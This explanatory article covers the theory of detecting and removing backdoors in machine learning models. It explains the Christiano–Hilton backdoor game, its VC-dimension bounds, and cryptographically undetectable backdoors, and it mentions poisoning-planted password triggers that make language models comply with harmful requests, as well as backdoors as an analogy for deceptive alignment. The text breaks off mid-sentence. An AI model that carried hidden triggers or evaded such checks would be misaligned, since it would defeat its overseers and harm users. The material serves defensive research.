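# Backdoor defense when the defender controls or observes the training process

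## What is a backdoor, and what can a defender know about training?

A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and outputs a label or a number. A backdoor is a change to a model that alters its output on rare inputs and leaves its output the same almost everywhere else. Any input on which the backdoor changes the output is called a trigger. Security researchers have been building backdoors and detectors for them since about 2017. More recently, theorists have studied what any detector could achieve, and the answer depends heavily on what the defender knows about how the model was trained.

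*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier approves or refuses applications based on the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests it on held-out applications, finds it accurate and deploys it. But the company has built in a backdoor that guarantees approval for any application after a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the amount, and it sells advice on which digits to change. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example of a tax fraud screen with 90% accuracy, where the model can contain a secret whitelist of people whose filings always pass without being altered. A trigger may therefore be a fixed rare input, or an ordinary input that someone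 with a secret key has slightly altered.

The bank's test is unlikely to catch this backdoor because random applications rarely contain a trigger. Suppose the backdoor changes the decision on one application in a million. If the bank tests 10,000 random applications, the chance that none of them is a trigger is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%. For a 95% chance of including even one trigger, the bank needs roughly three million applications, all with known correct answers. Even then, the expected three triggers would be hard to notice among the roughly 300,000 ordinary mistakes that a classifier with 90% accuracy would make. The original 10,000 applications are enough to measure accuracy to within about 0.6 percentage points, but a backdoor this rare barely affects accuracy.

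A backdoor can also affect far fewer than one in a million applications, which makes it even harder for the bank to find. If an application is a string of 64 bits and the backdoor changes the answer on exactly one of the 2^64 possible strings, a tester who tries a million random strings a second will take about 585,000 years on average to find it. The attacker already knows which string to submit.

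### Four tasks that go by the name of defense

1. Telling whether a model has a backdoor. The bank faces this question once, before it deploys the classifier.
2. Telling whether a given input is a trigger. This question comes up afresh with every application.
3. Removing the backdoor, which means replacing the model, or its answer on one input, by a clean one.
4. Reconstructing the trigger rule, the function that decides which inputs are triggers.

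A defender can detect a backdoor, reconstruct its trigger or mitigate the attack, and can do nearly any one of these without doing another. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) divides defense into these three tasks and places mitigation after detection.

A defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it first. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which works on germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Even after a defender has found a backdoor, removing it completely is still an unsolved problem, and mitigation reduces the threat but may leave some of the vulnerability, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). This is the final report of a multi-year programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community.

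Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a supplier who modifies a model directly can make it infeasible for anyone without the secret key to find any input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert (one-way functions). However, anyone who can read that model's description can check whether a given input is a trigger.

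Reconstructing the trigger rule matters because many backdoors have more than one trigger. A defender can block a single word if the rule is "the text contains this word", but when an unlimited number of inputs satisfy the rule, the attacker can replace each blocked trigger with a new one. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) therefore treats reconstruction as a separate goal from detecting a backdoor, eliciting a single trigger, or removing the behavior.

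Detecting a trigger and recovering the clean answer are equivalent tasks when the model only answers yes or no. A defender who knows that an input is a trigger can flip the model's answer to get the clean one, and a defender who can work out the clean answer can detect a trigger by comparing it with the model's answer. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) relies on this equivalence. With three or more possible answers, the clean answer still lets a defender detect a trigger, but detecting a trigger only shows that the model's answer is wrong, not which answer is right.

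### What the defender may hold

Most practical work assumes the defender knows little about training. The IARPA programme concentrated on finished models because, as Reese and colleagues explain, many organizations get their models from vendors or public repositories and see little or nothing of the training data and process. A company that trains its own model is in a far better position, as is a customer who gives a contractor both the data and the code. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) sorts earlier defenses into three groups: some reduce the effect of any possible backdoor without checking whether one exists, some need the corrupted training data so they can look for differences between clean and backdoored data or models, and some need only the model and a few correctly labeled samples.

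The table is ordered from least knowledge to most. "Black-box" usually means access to only a model's outputs, and "white-box" means access to its full description.

| The defender holds | What this makes possible | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on chosen inputs (black-box) | Query the model and combine its answers | Removal methods of Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024 |
| The weights (white-box) | Look for statistical anomalies in the parameters, or follow the computation on one input | Weight analysis in Reese and colleagues |
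| The input distribution | Draw typical inputs and see how the suspect model labels them | The defender of Christiano and colleagues |
| Clean labeled samples | Check accuracy and estimate correct answers independently of the model | Some removal methods of Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024 |
| The training data and algorithm | Search the data for planted examples, or train again | Data-based defenses |
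| The random choices | Repeat the same training run | Proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 |
| The full training record | See every intermediate step, including any secret used along the way | A variant that Christiano and colleagues propose for study |

The table is ordered for convenience, since a defender can have something low in the table and lack something above it. The defender in Christiano and colleagues' work has the weights and can draw typical inputs, but its only labels come from the suspect model. The defender in Goldwasser and colleagues' 2024 work never looks inside the model, but in some constructions it gets correct labels. Each defender has something the other lacks, so a result proved for one does not automatically apply to the other.

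A defender with enough clean labels can trivially defeat any backdoor by discarding the suspect model and training a new one. A removal method that uses clean labels is therefore only interesting if it needs far fewer resources than training from scratch. With only a small number of clean labels, a defender can still check the model's average accuracy without relying on the supplier's word. Confirming that the error rate is around ε takes on the order of 1/ε² random samples.

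### How the attacker's secret gets in

The defender's knowledge has to be considered alongside the installation channel, the part of model-making through which the attacker's secret enters. Kaneko lists six such channels.

- The labels of training examples. In the first attack of this kind, from 2017, the attackers pasted a small patch onto some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choosing, and the classifier learned to associate the patch with the class.
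- Chosen training inputs, which the attacker optimizes against the trigger rule. The labels may all be correct.
- The random choices made in training, such as the starting values of the weights.
- The weights, written directly into the model.
- A secret supplied when the model is used, for instance a key in the instructions that accompany each input.
- An external service that the model consults while it runs.

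NIST (2025), the US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, uses slightly different categories from Kaneko's list. It separates control of the training data, labels, model and source code, and counts the random number generator as source code. It also describes backdoors in the architecture, where the attacker alters the structure of the network. These fit most naturally beside the weights in Kaneko's list.

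Knowledge of training helps a defender only if it covers what the attacker tampered with. A bank that audits every training example won't detect a backdoor that the supplier wrote into the weights afterwards. Even if the bank verifies both the data and the algorithm, the supplier can still plant a backdoor by rigging the random choices used in training. An audit may also fall short when it does cover what the attacker changed. According to NIST, cleaning the training data works better when the attacker has corrupted a relatively large fraction of it, and less well against stealthy attacks.

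### Four ideas from learning theory and cryptography

The theory of backdoor defense borrows its measures of difficulty from two older fields. A simplified bank is enough to explain them.

*VC dimension* measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "approve if income is at least T" have a VC dimension of 1. A single applicant can be approved or refused depending on T, but for two applicants with different incomes, no T approves the poorer and refuses the richer. The class of all possible rules for a population of 1,000 applicants has a VC dimension of 1,000, because it includes every pattern of decisions.

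Suppose the threshold T is 30,000 and an attacker wants a backdoor that approves somebody who earns 20,000. With threshold rules, the attacker has to lower T to 20,000, which also approves everybody who earns between 20,000 and 30,000, and testing may well reveal this. If arbitrary rules are allowed, the attacker can change only that one decision.

*PAC learning* ("probably approximately correct") is the standard definition of learning from random labeled examples. A class of functions is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, finds a close approximation to any function in the class with high probability, whatever distribution the inputs come from. The user sets both the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure. For threshold rules, the learner can guess that T equals the lowest income among the approved applicants it has seen. This guess is never below the true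 threshold, so it errs only on people between the two. If the sample includes anyone from the 1% of applicants just above the true threshold, the error is at most 1%. A sample of 300 misses all of them with probability 0.99^300, about 5%, so it gives an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

An algorithm is usually considered feasible if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. At n = 100 and a billion steps per second, an algorithm that takes n³ steps finishes in a millisecond, while one that takes 2^n steps runs for about 40 trillion years. A learner or a defense is efficient if it runs in polynomial time. A probability is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1 divided by every polynomial in n, so the chance of success stays negligible even if an attempt is repeated a feasible number of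 times.

*Computational indistinguishability* applies the same standard to telling two sources apart. A tester receives a sample from one of the sources and outputs 0 or 1. The sources are computationally indistinguishable if, for every polynomial-time tester, the probability of outputting 1 is the same for both up to a negligible difference. For example, one source might be a million fair coin flips, and the other a million bits that a good pseudorandom generator produces from a random 128-bit seed. The generator can produce at most 2^128 different strings, a tiny fraction of the 2^1,000,000 that coin flips can produce. A tester with unlimited time could list all the generator's strings, check whether the sample is among them, and almost never be wrong. If the generator is as good as cryptographers believe, a tester with a feasible amount of time does barely better than guessing.

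### Why attention moved to the single input

The bank would most like to solve the first task, which is to inspect the classifier once and then trust it. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is sometimes impossible. For certain training methods, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier who tampers only with the random choices made in training can produce backdoored models that are computationally indistinguishable from clean ones, even to a tester who sees every weight. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that, for a class of deep networks, backdoored models can be statistically close to clean ones, which also limits testers with unlimited time.

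These theorems cover particular families of networks and do not imply that every backdoor escapes every test. In the IARPA competitions, methods that reconstruct the trigger from the model did well, arguably best of all. Reese and colleagues report that statistical analysis of the weights was fast and worked best on smaller models but did much worse on large ones. They judge traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models. A clean result from such a detector is evidence about the backdoors people have thought of so far, but it cannot guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

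Because of the undetectability result, Christiano and colleagues studied the second task instead, where the defender receives the model and one input and must decide whether that input is a trigger. To use a backdoor, the attacker must send the model a trigger, so the defender can examine the trigger itself, which isn't available during an inspection before deployment. Even if clean and backdoored models look alike, a backdoored model paired with its trigger may look different from a clean model paired with an ordinary input.

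Checking inputs when the model is used has two drawbacks compared with inspecting the model once. The check has to run on every input, so its speed matters more. It also protects only against an attacker who gets a single opportunity to modify the model, because the defender then effectively makes the last change. The protection doesn't extend to an attacker who can study the check and then rework the model.

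## How does the backdoor game work, and why must the trigger be random?

Christiano and colleagues treat judging one model together with one input as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both players know a class F of functions that map n bits to 0 or 1. For the bank, F might contain every yes-or-no classifier that one neural network can compute with different weights. Both also know a number ε, which limits how often the backdoor may change the answer. The defender commits to a detection strategy, and the attacker knows it before making the first move.

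1. The attacker chooses a distribution D over the inputs and a clean function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker looks at x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F.
4. A fair coin decides which pair the defender receives: the clean function f with a fresh random input x from D, or the backdoored function f* with the trigger x*. The defender answers "accept" or "reject".

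The defender wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored pair. The attacker can't choose just any f*, because it has to be ε-valid:

P(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε for x drawn from D, and f*(x*) ≠ f(x*).

The function f* may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs, and it must differ on the trigger x*. A defender who receives an f* that breaks either condition wins regardless of their answer. The attacker therefore gains nothing from a draw of x* for which F contains no ε-valid function. For models that output a number, Christiano and colleagues suggest a similar rule, in which the squared difference between f* and f averages at most ε over D and the two differ by at least 1 on the trigger.

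A class F is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some detection strategy wins this game with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including attackers with unlimited computing power. This means that for every D and f, even if the attacker picks the f* that minimizes the strategy's chance of winning for each x*, that chance averaged over the random draw of x* is at least 1 − δ.

A defender who guesses wins half the time, so a confidence of one half is worthless. The fair coin is only used for scoring and doesn't imply that half of all loan applications are triggers. The chance of winning is the average of the success rates on clean and backdoored pairs, so a defender with δ = 1% who catches every trigger may still reject 2% of ordinary inputs. The bank would then stop 20,000 out of a million honest applications, so a useful δ has to be far smaller than 1%.

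### What the defender holds

The defender receives the full description of the suspect function f', the input x', the answer f'(x'), and the numbers ε and δ. It can also ask for random examples, each an input from D with the label f' assigns to it.

The defender needs these examples for their inputs. The attacker chose D, so without samples the defender wouldn't know which inputs are typical. The labels add no information, since anyone with the description of f' can run it to compute them.

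If f' is the backdoored function, it also produces the labels. A rare backdoor will probably change none of them, for the same reason that the bank's test is likely to miss it. The defender can therefore trust nearly all of the labels, but it can't assume that f'(x'), the one it has to judge, is correct.

### Why the order of moves matters

The attacker has to choose f before seeing the trigger. Christiano and colleagues show why with a very simple class, the point functions, each of which is 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. For example, if n = 10 and D is uniform, there are 1,024 equally likely inputs. The function f_a is 1 only on input a, like a fraud screen that flags exactly one of 1,024 possible tax filings.

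The VC dimension of this class is 1, the lowest value that a class with more than one function can have. A point function can label any single input 0 or 1, but no point function labels two inputs 1. Two different point functions f_a and f_b disagree on exactly two inputs, a and b, so any backdoor in this class changes the answer on 2/1,024 of the inputs, or about 0.2%. Suppose ε is at least that large. (If ε were smaller, no f* would be ε-valid, and the defender could win by always accepting.)

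Under the actual rules, the attacker commits to some f_a before learning x*. With probability 1,023/1,024, x* differs from a. The clean function then outputs 0 on x*, so f* must output 1 there, and the only point function that does so is the one that outputs 1 on x* and 0 everywhere else. The defender therefore receives a function together with the only input on which it outputs 1. With a clean pair, this happens with probability only 1/1,024.

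The defender should therefore reject whenever the output is 1. This rule fails on a clean pair only if the random x equals a, and on a backdoored pair only if x* equals a, because f* must then output 0 on a. Each of these has probability 1/1,024, so the defender wins with probability 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9%. If the attacker picks a at random, no other strategy does better.

Now suppose the attacker sees x* before choosing f. The attacker uses f_x*, which flags the trigger, as the clean function, and f_b, for a random input b, as the backdoored function. (If b equals x*, the attacker keeps f_b as the backdoored function and picks a different point function at random as the clean one.) The two functions still differ on the trigger and on only 0.2% of inputs, so f* is ε-valid.

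The defender now receives a random point function and an unrelated random input in both cases. The clean pair and the backdoored pair have exactly the same distribution, so the defender cannot tell them apart, even with unlimited time.

| When the attacker chooses f | Chance of output 1, clean pair | Chance of output 1, backdoored pair | Defender's best chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing x* | 1/1,024 | 1,023/1,024 | 1,023/1,024 |
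| After seeing x* | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 | 1/2 |

In the case where the defender loses, the clean function already made an exception for x*, and the attacker moved that exception somewhere else. Christiano and colleagues describe this as removing an existing backdoor instead of adding a new one. The resulting function looks ordinary on x*, so the defender has nothing to find.

An attacker who could choose the trigger would win in much the same way, even after committing to f. The attacker would choose a, the one input that f_a flags, as the trigger and supply some other f_b. The defender would again see an ordinary-looking 0 and could win with probability at most 1/2 + 1/2,048, or about 50.05%. This attack makes sense in practice because the one person on a fraud watchlist has the best reason to pay a supplier for a new list.

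The harm from a chosen trigger depends on the class, however. Suppose the attacker chooses all of D, f, f* and x* in the bank example, where the class is income thresholds. Moving the threshold changes the decision for everybody between its old and new positions, so an ε-valid change can affect only somebody with at most a fraction ε of applicants between them and the new threshold. A defender who knows D well enough to reject everybody that close will catch every trigger and wrongly reject at most a fraction 2ε of ordinary applicants. With point functions, the same rule would reject every input, because an ε-valid change can affect any of them.

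### Which attackers get a random trigger?

The random trigger is the most artificial rule in the game. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post that accompanied the paper, presents it as a simple proxy. The game needs something to break the symmetry between f and f*. The work was motivated by the case of a model that behaves well only during training, where the real difference lies in the model's internal reasoning and is hard to formalize.

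Some real attackers face a trigger they didn't choose. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who can change part of the bank's training data and wants his own application approved. He can't choose his age or income history, so from the bank's point of view he is a draw from the population of applicants. The paper's game has the same order of moves as the backdoor game. The training sample and the target are both drawn at random from a distribution, then the attacker sees them and replaces up to a fraction η of the sample. The learner has to label the target correctly using the altered sample.

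People who tamper with loan models aren't a random sample of applicants. Suppose they all belong to the 10% whom the clean model would refuse. If the defender misses 0.2% of triggers drawn from the whole population, it misses at most 2% of those drawn from this group, even if every miss falls there. The guarantee therefore still holds in a weaker form when the attackers are a selected group, but it weakens further as the group shrinks and doesn't cover a single hand-picked input.

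The game is a poor model of backdoors triggered by secret passwords. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a short talk about this work, Hilton (2024) gives a password for a language model as a typical trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes two such backdoors: one phrase makes a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, and another makes it produce gibberish. An attacker would naturally choose a phrase that ordinary users never type. The probability of such a phrase under the distribution of ordinary prompts is practically zero, so the limit ε hardly restricts what the attacker can do to prompts that contain it. The defender might notice that such a prompt is strange, but the game doesn't provide this clue because x* comes from the same distribution as any ordinary input.

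The tax evasion service from the earlier example falls in between. The supplier doesn't choose the customer's filing but decides how to alter the address, so the altered filing is no longer a random draw.

Other models let the attacker choose the input but restrict it in other ways. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) fixes the learning task in advance and has the defender train the classifier. The attacker sends a batch of inputs, and the defender must answer most of them correctly or flag the batch, while rarely flagging ordinary batches. Compared with the backdoor game, the attacker gains control over the inputs but loses control over the distribution, so neither definition is stronger than the other. The removal model of Goldwasser and colleagues differs from the backdoor game in a similar way.

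The Alignment Research Center suggests other ways to break the symmetry. One is to require that the clean function come from training on a dataset. Another is to let the attacker choose the trigger as long as it satisfies some formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check. A third is to limit the attacker's computing power.

### Both functions come from one known class

A random trigger alone doesn't protect the defender. Suppose F contains every possible function on the 1,024 inputs. The attacker builds f by flipping a fair coin for each input, waits for x*, and then reverses the answer on x* alone. The result is still 1,024 fair coin flips, independent of x*. The defender again sees a random function and an unrelated random input, so it can't guess correctly with probability above one half.

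Point functions are defendable because the attacker can't change one answer without changing another. The game therefore needs a restricted class of functions, and the VC dimension measures how restricted it has to be.

The requirement that f* belong to F is easy to justify. If the bank has specified the network's architecture, any weights the supplier delivers give a function in the class. If the bank expects a simple threshold rule and receives something else, it can reject the model without further testing. The requirement that the clean function belong to F is just as easy to justify if F is the class of all networks with that architecture, but such a class is very flexible, which helps the attacker. A bank that assumes a smaller class gets a stronger guarantee, but only if that assumption is correct.

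Strictly speaking, F is also a set of descriptions of functions. The defender receives one particular program, and a different program can compute the same function. This matters only if the defender's time is limited, since one program may then be much harder to analyze than an equivalent one. With unlimited time, the defender can compute the function's output on every input.

### The clean answer is exact

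The defender must decide whether f'(x') equals f(x'), and f is the only standard of correctness in the game. If the honest model wrongly refuses a good applicant, that refusal counts as clean. A defender can therefore win every round while the bank's model still makes all of the honest model's mistakes.

Assuming exact labels is a mild assumption when f is a model, since a model gives a definite answer on every input. The assumption is stronger when f stands for the truth, such as who will repay a loan, because two applicants with identical forms may behave differently. Research on data poisoning suggests how much label noise increases the error. With exact labels, Hanneke and colleagues proved that the best achievable error on a targeted input is proportional to dη, where d is the VC dimension and η is the fraction of the training data that the attacker can replace. Chornomaz, Koren and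 colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, kept the same order of moves but allowed noisy labels. They found that the error in excess of the best function in the class then grows like √(dη).

If d = 10 and the attacker controls one example in 100,000, dη is 0.01% and √(dη) is 1%. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, but they suggest that noise can make a small amount of tampering much more harmful. They concern poisoned training data and don't directly give a bound for the backdoor game.

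### The attacker gets one chance

The attacker may know the detection strategy in advance. The guarantee already covers this, because the strategy has to succeed even against the f* that is worst for it. But the attacker can't predict the defender's random choices or rework the model once the check is in place.

The game also tests the defender on only one trigger. Suppose an attacker has installed 100 triggers and can try them all, and the defender misses each one independently with probability 1%. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A bank that uses such a check would therefore need to act on the first rejection, for example by taking the model out of service.

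### The defender knows the inputs but not the training

The game uses the same distribution D to measure how rare the backdoor is, draw the trigger, and generate the defender's examples. If the bank samples last year's applicants and this year's are different, the guarantee no longer applies as stated. Knowing the distribution is therefore an advantage, and the bank has to keep its samples up to date.

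The defender sees no part of the training, including the data, the learning algorithm and the random choices, while the attacker can write f* directly. An attacker who poisons training data has less freedom because, as Kaneko points out, they never choose the function directly. A defender's strategy that wins the game also works against a poisoner, provided that the poisoned model is within ε of the clean one, both belong to F, and the trigger was random. A proof that the defender loses doesn't automatically carry over, because it may rely on an f* that no poisoned dataset could produce.

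## When can a defender with unlimited computing power win?

If the defender in the backdoor game can compute for as long as it likes, its chances depend on two numbers. One is ε, the fraction of inputs on which the backdoored function may differ from the clean one. The other is d, the VC dimension of the class F. In their Theorem 4.1, Christiano and colleagues proved that the highest confidence with which F is ε-defendable is

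max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)).

Here Θ(dε) is a quantity that stays between two fixed multiples of dε as d grows. The 1/2 appears because a defender can always guess. The confidence therefore tends to 1 exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/d.

The proof shows that an attacker can hold any defender to 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or to 1/2 if that is larger, and that one defender always achieves at least 1 − 15dε. For d = 10 and a backdoor that may change one answer in 10,000, the best possible guarantee is therefore between 0.985 and 0.99955.

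### The attacker flips one point of a shattered set

A class F of VC dimension d has a shattered set, meaning d inputs that its functions can label in all 2^d ways. If D is uniform on such a set, the attacker can reuse the earlier attack on the class of all functions on 1,024 inputs. The attacker labels the inputs by coin flips, waits for x*, and reverses only the label of x*. F contains a function with the new labels because the set is shattered, and the defender can only guess.

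The difficulty for the attacker is that each input now has probability 1/d. Reversing one label changes the answer on a fraction 1/d of inputs, which breaks the rules if ε is smaller than that. The attacker therefore makes most of the shattered set rare:

1. Pick one input s from the set. Give each of the other d − 1 inputs probability ε, and give s all the rest. (If ε is above 1/(d − 1), the others share the whole probability equally.)
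2. Choose a clean function that labels s as 0 and the other inputs by coin flips.
3. If x* is one of the rare inputs, reverse its label and no other. If x* is s, give up, since no ε-valid change exists.

A defender who sees s always wins by accepting. On a rare input, the clean pair and the backdoored pair have the same distribution, so the defender wins half the time. Rare inputs come up with probability (d − 1)ε, so the defender wins with probability at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. This argument randomizes f, which the attacker can't do under the game's rules, but the bound still holds because any strategy does no better on at least one fixed f than it does on average over random choices of f.

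With d = 10 and ε = 0.0001, nine inputs have probability 0.01% each and s has 99.91%. The attack is possible only on the nine rare inputs, where the best defender does no better than random guessing. The defender therefore loses half of the 0.09% of rounds that involve a rare input, which gives the ceiling of 0.99955. The ceiling is high only because the attack is rarely possible.

### Predicting the clean answer from a few examples

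Detecting a trigger is equivalent to recovering the clean answer f(x'), so the defender must predict the label of a new input from a small number of random examples.

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth (1988), in *Predicting 0, 1-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points*, gave a method that does this for any class. Take m inputs, of which m − 1 are labeled examples and one is the new input. The method works as follows:

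1. Before looking at any labels, list every way in which functions in F can label the m inputs.
2. Connect two labelings if they differ on exactly one input. The result is the one-inclusion graph.
3. Give every connection a direction, so that no labeling has more than d connections pointing away from it. Haussler and colleagues proved that this is always possible when the VC dimension is d.
4. Now look at the m − 1 known labels. At most two labelings fit them, one for each possible answer on the new input. If only one fits, use its answer. If both fit, they are connected, so follow the direction of the connection.

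This method errs with probability at most d/m. All m inputs are independent draws from D, so each is equally likely to be the new one. The method errs only if the connection for the new input points away from the true labeling. At most d connections do, so at most d of the m possible choices of new input lead to an error. *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (2022) gives a more general form of this leave-one-out argument.

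Income thresholds are a simple example with d = 1. Each possible labeling of m applicants approves the k richest, for some k from 0 to m, so the labelings form a chain. If every connection in the chain points toward fewer approvals, the method gives the same answers as the earlier threshold learner, which refuses anyone poorer than the poorest approved applicant in the sample. The method errs only if the new applicant is the poorest of those the true rule approves, which has probability at most 1/m.

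*The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model* (2001) shows that no method can improve on d/m by more than a factor that tends to 1. A more obvious learner picks any function in F that agrees with all the examples. According to Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022), in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*, the standard error bound for that learner has an extra factor of about log(m/d), which is 5.3 for d = 10 and m = 2,001. Christiano and colleagues use the one-inclusion method to keep this factor out of their theorem.

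### Relearning and voting

The defender applies this prediction method many times. Christiano and colleagues adapted this strategy from Hanneke and colleagues' work on poisoned training data, and the Alignment Research Center calls it "distillation plus ensembling".

1. Let m be the smallest whole number greater than 1/(5ε).
2. Draw m − 1 inputs from D and label them with the suspect function f'.
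3. Predict the label of x' from these examples, without using f'(x').
4. Repeat with fresh examples until there are r predictions.
5. Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from f'(x'). Otherwise accept.

Suppose first that the defender received the clean pair. Each prediction is wrong with probability at most d/m, so on average at most a fraction d/m of the votes are wrong. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. The chance that more than half the votes are wrong is therefore at most 2d/m.

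With the backdoored pair, a vote can be wrong for two reasons. The sample may include an input on which f* and f disagree, so the predictor learns from a false label. Or all the labels may be correct and the predictor may still give the wrong answer. If half of the votes are wrong, one of these reasons must explain the errors in at least a quarter of all votes.

- *False labels.* Each example has a false label with probability at most ε, so a sample of m − 1 examples contains one with probability at most (m − 1)ε, which is at most 1/5. The samples are independent of each other. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent events strays from its expected value, puts the chance that a quarter or more of the samples contain a false label at no more than exp(−2(1/4 − 1/5)²r) = exp(−r/200).
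- *Honest mistakes.* With correct labels the predictor errs with probability at most d/m, so Markov's inequality gives at most 4d/m for a quarter or more of the votes.

The proof needs the trigger to be random for the second of these bounds. The limit d/m holds for an input drawn from D independently of f, as x* is. An attacker who could choose x* would choose an input that the predictor usually gets wrong.

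The coin makes each pair equally likely, so the defender's overall chance of failure is at most the average of the two cases, 3d/m + ½·exp(−r/200). Since m is greater than 1/(5ε), the first term is below 15dε. The defender can make the second term arbitrarily small by adding votes.

For d = 10 and ε = 0.0001, 1/(5ε) is 2,000, so m = 2,001 and each vote uses 2,000 examples.

| Source of error | Bound | Value |
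|---|---|---|
| One prediction from correct labels | d/m | 0.5% |
| Rejecting a clean pair | 2d/m | 1.0% |
| A false label somewhere in one sample | (m − 1)ε | 20% |
| Missing a trigger through honest mistakes | 4d/m | 2.0% |
| Missing a trigger through false labels, with 2,222 votes | exp(−r/200) | 0.0015% |
| Overall failure | 3d/m + ½·exp(−r/200) | 1.5% |

With 2,222 votes, the defender wins with probability at least 0.985. This takes about 4.4 million draws from D. The suspect model labels them all, so the bank needs millions of typical applications but doesn't need to know the correct answers. The 1% bound on false alarms is still too high for a bank that checks every application. Lowering it to 0.01% requires an m of about 200,000, and the proof then holds only if the backdoor changes at most one answer in a million.

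### Why the samples are small and the votes many

More examples normally make a learner better, but here they also make it more likely to learn the backdoor. If each vote in the example used 20,000 training examples instead of 2,000, a backdoor that changes one answer in 10,000 would put at least one false label into about 86% of the samples. The proof must assume that a single false label can ruin a prediction, so most votes might give the backdoor's answer, and further votes would only reinforce it. Each sample must therefore be small enough that a clear majority of samples contain no false labels.

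With samples that small, one vote isn't reliable enough. Its chance of failure, averaged over the two pairs, is at most d/m + (m − 1)ε/2. The first term falls as m grows and the second rises, so the bound can't be pushed below about √(2dε). In the example, the best choice is m ≈ 447, which gives a bound of 4.5%, three times the bound with voting. The gap widens for rarer backdoors. If ε falls by a factor of 100, the bound for many votes also falls by a factor of 100, but the bound for a single vote falls by only a factor of 10.

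Voting also protects against unlucky samples. The limit d/m holds only on average, and Aden-Ali and colleagues proved that individual runs of a one-inclusion method can do far worse. They sketch a case with VC dimension 1 and n examples in which about one sample in 2n + 1 yields a predictor that is wrong on half of all inputs. Drawing fresh examples for each vote makes it very unlikely that such samples determine the outcome.

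More votes can't help when x* is hard to predict. Every vote is on the same input, so if most samples lead to the wrong answer on x*, the majority will be wrong however often the defender repeats the procedure. This is why 3d/m remains even with unlimited votes.

### Where the guarantee becomes empty

The defender's guaranteed probability of winning, 1 − 15dε, falls to 1/2, the same as guessing, when ε reaches 1/(30d). The upper bound set by the attacker's strategy falls to 1/2 only when ε reaches 1/(d − 1). For d = 10, these values of ε are 1/300 and 1/9.

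| ε | Examples per vote | Guaranteed chance of winning | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | 0.9985 | 0.999955 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.985 | 0.99955 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.9955 |
| 1 in 300 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.985 |
| 1 in 100 | none (guess) | 0.5 | 0.955 |
| 1 in 9 | none (guess) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For values of ε between 1 in 300 and 1 in 9, the theorem does not settle whether a defender can beat guessing on every class of this VC dimension. The constant 15 is probably larger than necessary. For the point functions on 1,024 inputs, where d = 1 and ε = 2/1,024, the theorem guarantees a win rate of about 97%, but a defender who rejects every output of 1 wins 99.9% of the time.

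Christiano and colleagues attribute the result to the attacker having to choose a "strange" function when ε is small compared with 1/d. Relearning from a few examples produces a similar but more ordinary function, which is likely to differ from the attacker's on the trigger. They describe relearning as a kind of regularization, meaning a method that pushes a learner toward simpler or more typical functions.

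### Drawing a nearby function instead of relearning

Other kinds of regularization can work too. Christiano and colleagues analyze a defender who looks at functions close to the suspect one instead of relearning it. The clean and backdoored functions differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, so they have nearly the same neighbors. If most neighbors of the clean function give the clean answer on x*, so will most neighbors of the backdoored function.

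The defender first chooses a prior P, which assigns a probability to each function in F. Let |h − f'| be the fraction of inputs, under D, on which h and f' differ. The defender draws one function h with probability proportional to

P(h) · exp(−m|h − f'|)

and accepts if h(x') = f'(x'). This is a Boltzmann distribution, a form borrowed from physics, and m is its inverse temperature. A large m concentrates the draw on functions very close to f', and a small m spreads it out. The letter is the same as before because m plays much the same part as the number of examples: exp(−m|h − f'|) is roughly the chance that m random inputs would show no difference between h and f'.

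Replacing f by f* changes the distance to any h by at most ε. This changes each exponential by at most a factor exp(mε), and rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 contributes at most another exp(mε). No function therefore becomes more than exp(2mε) times as likely to be drawn. This holds for every f* within ε of f, including one built around the trigger. The defender's chance of failure is then at most

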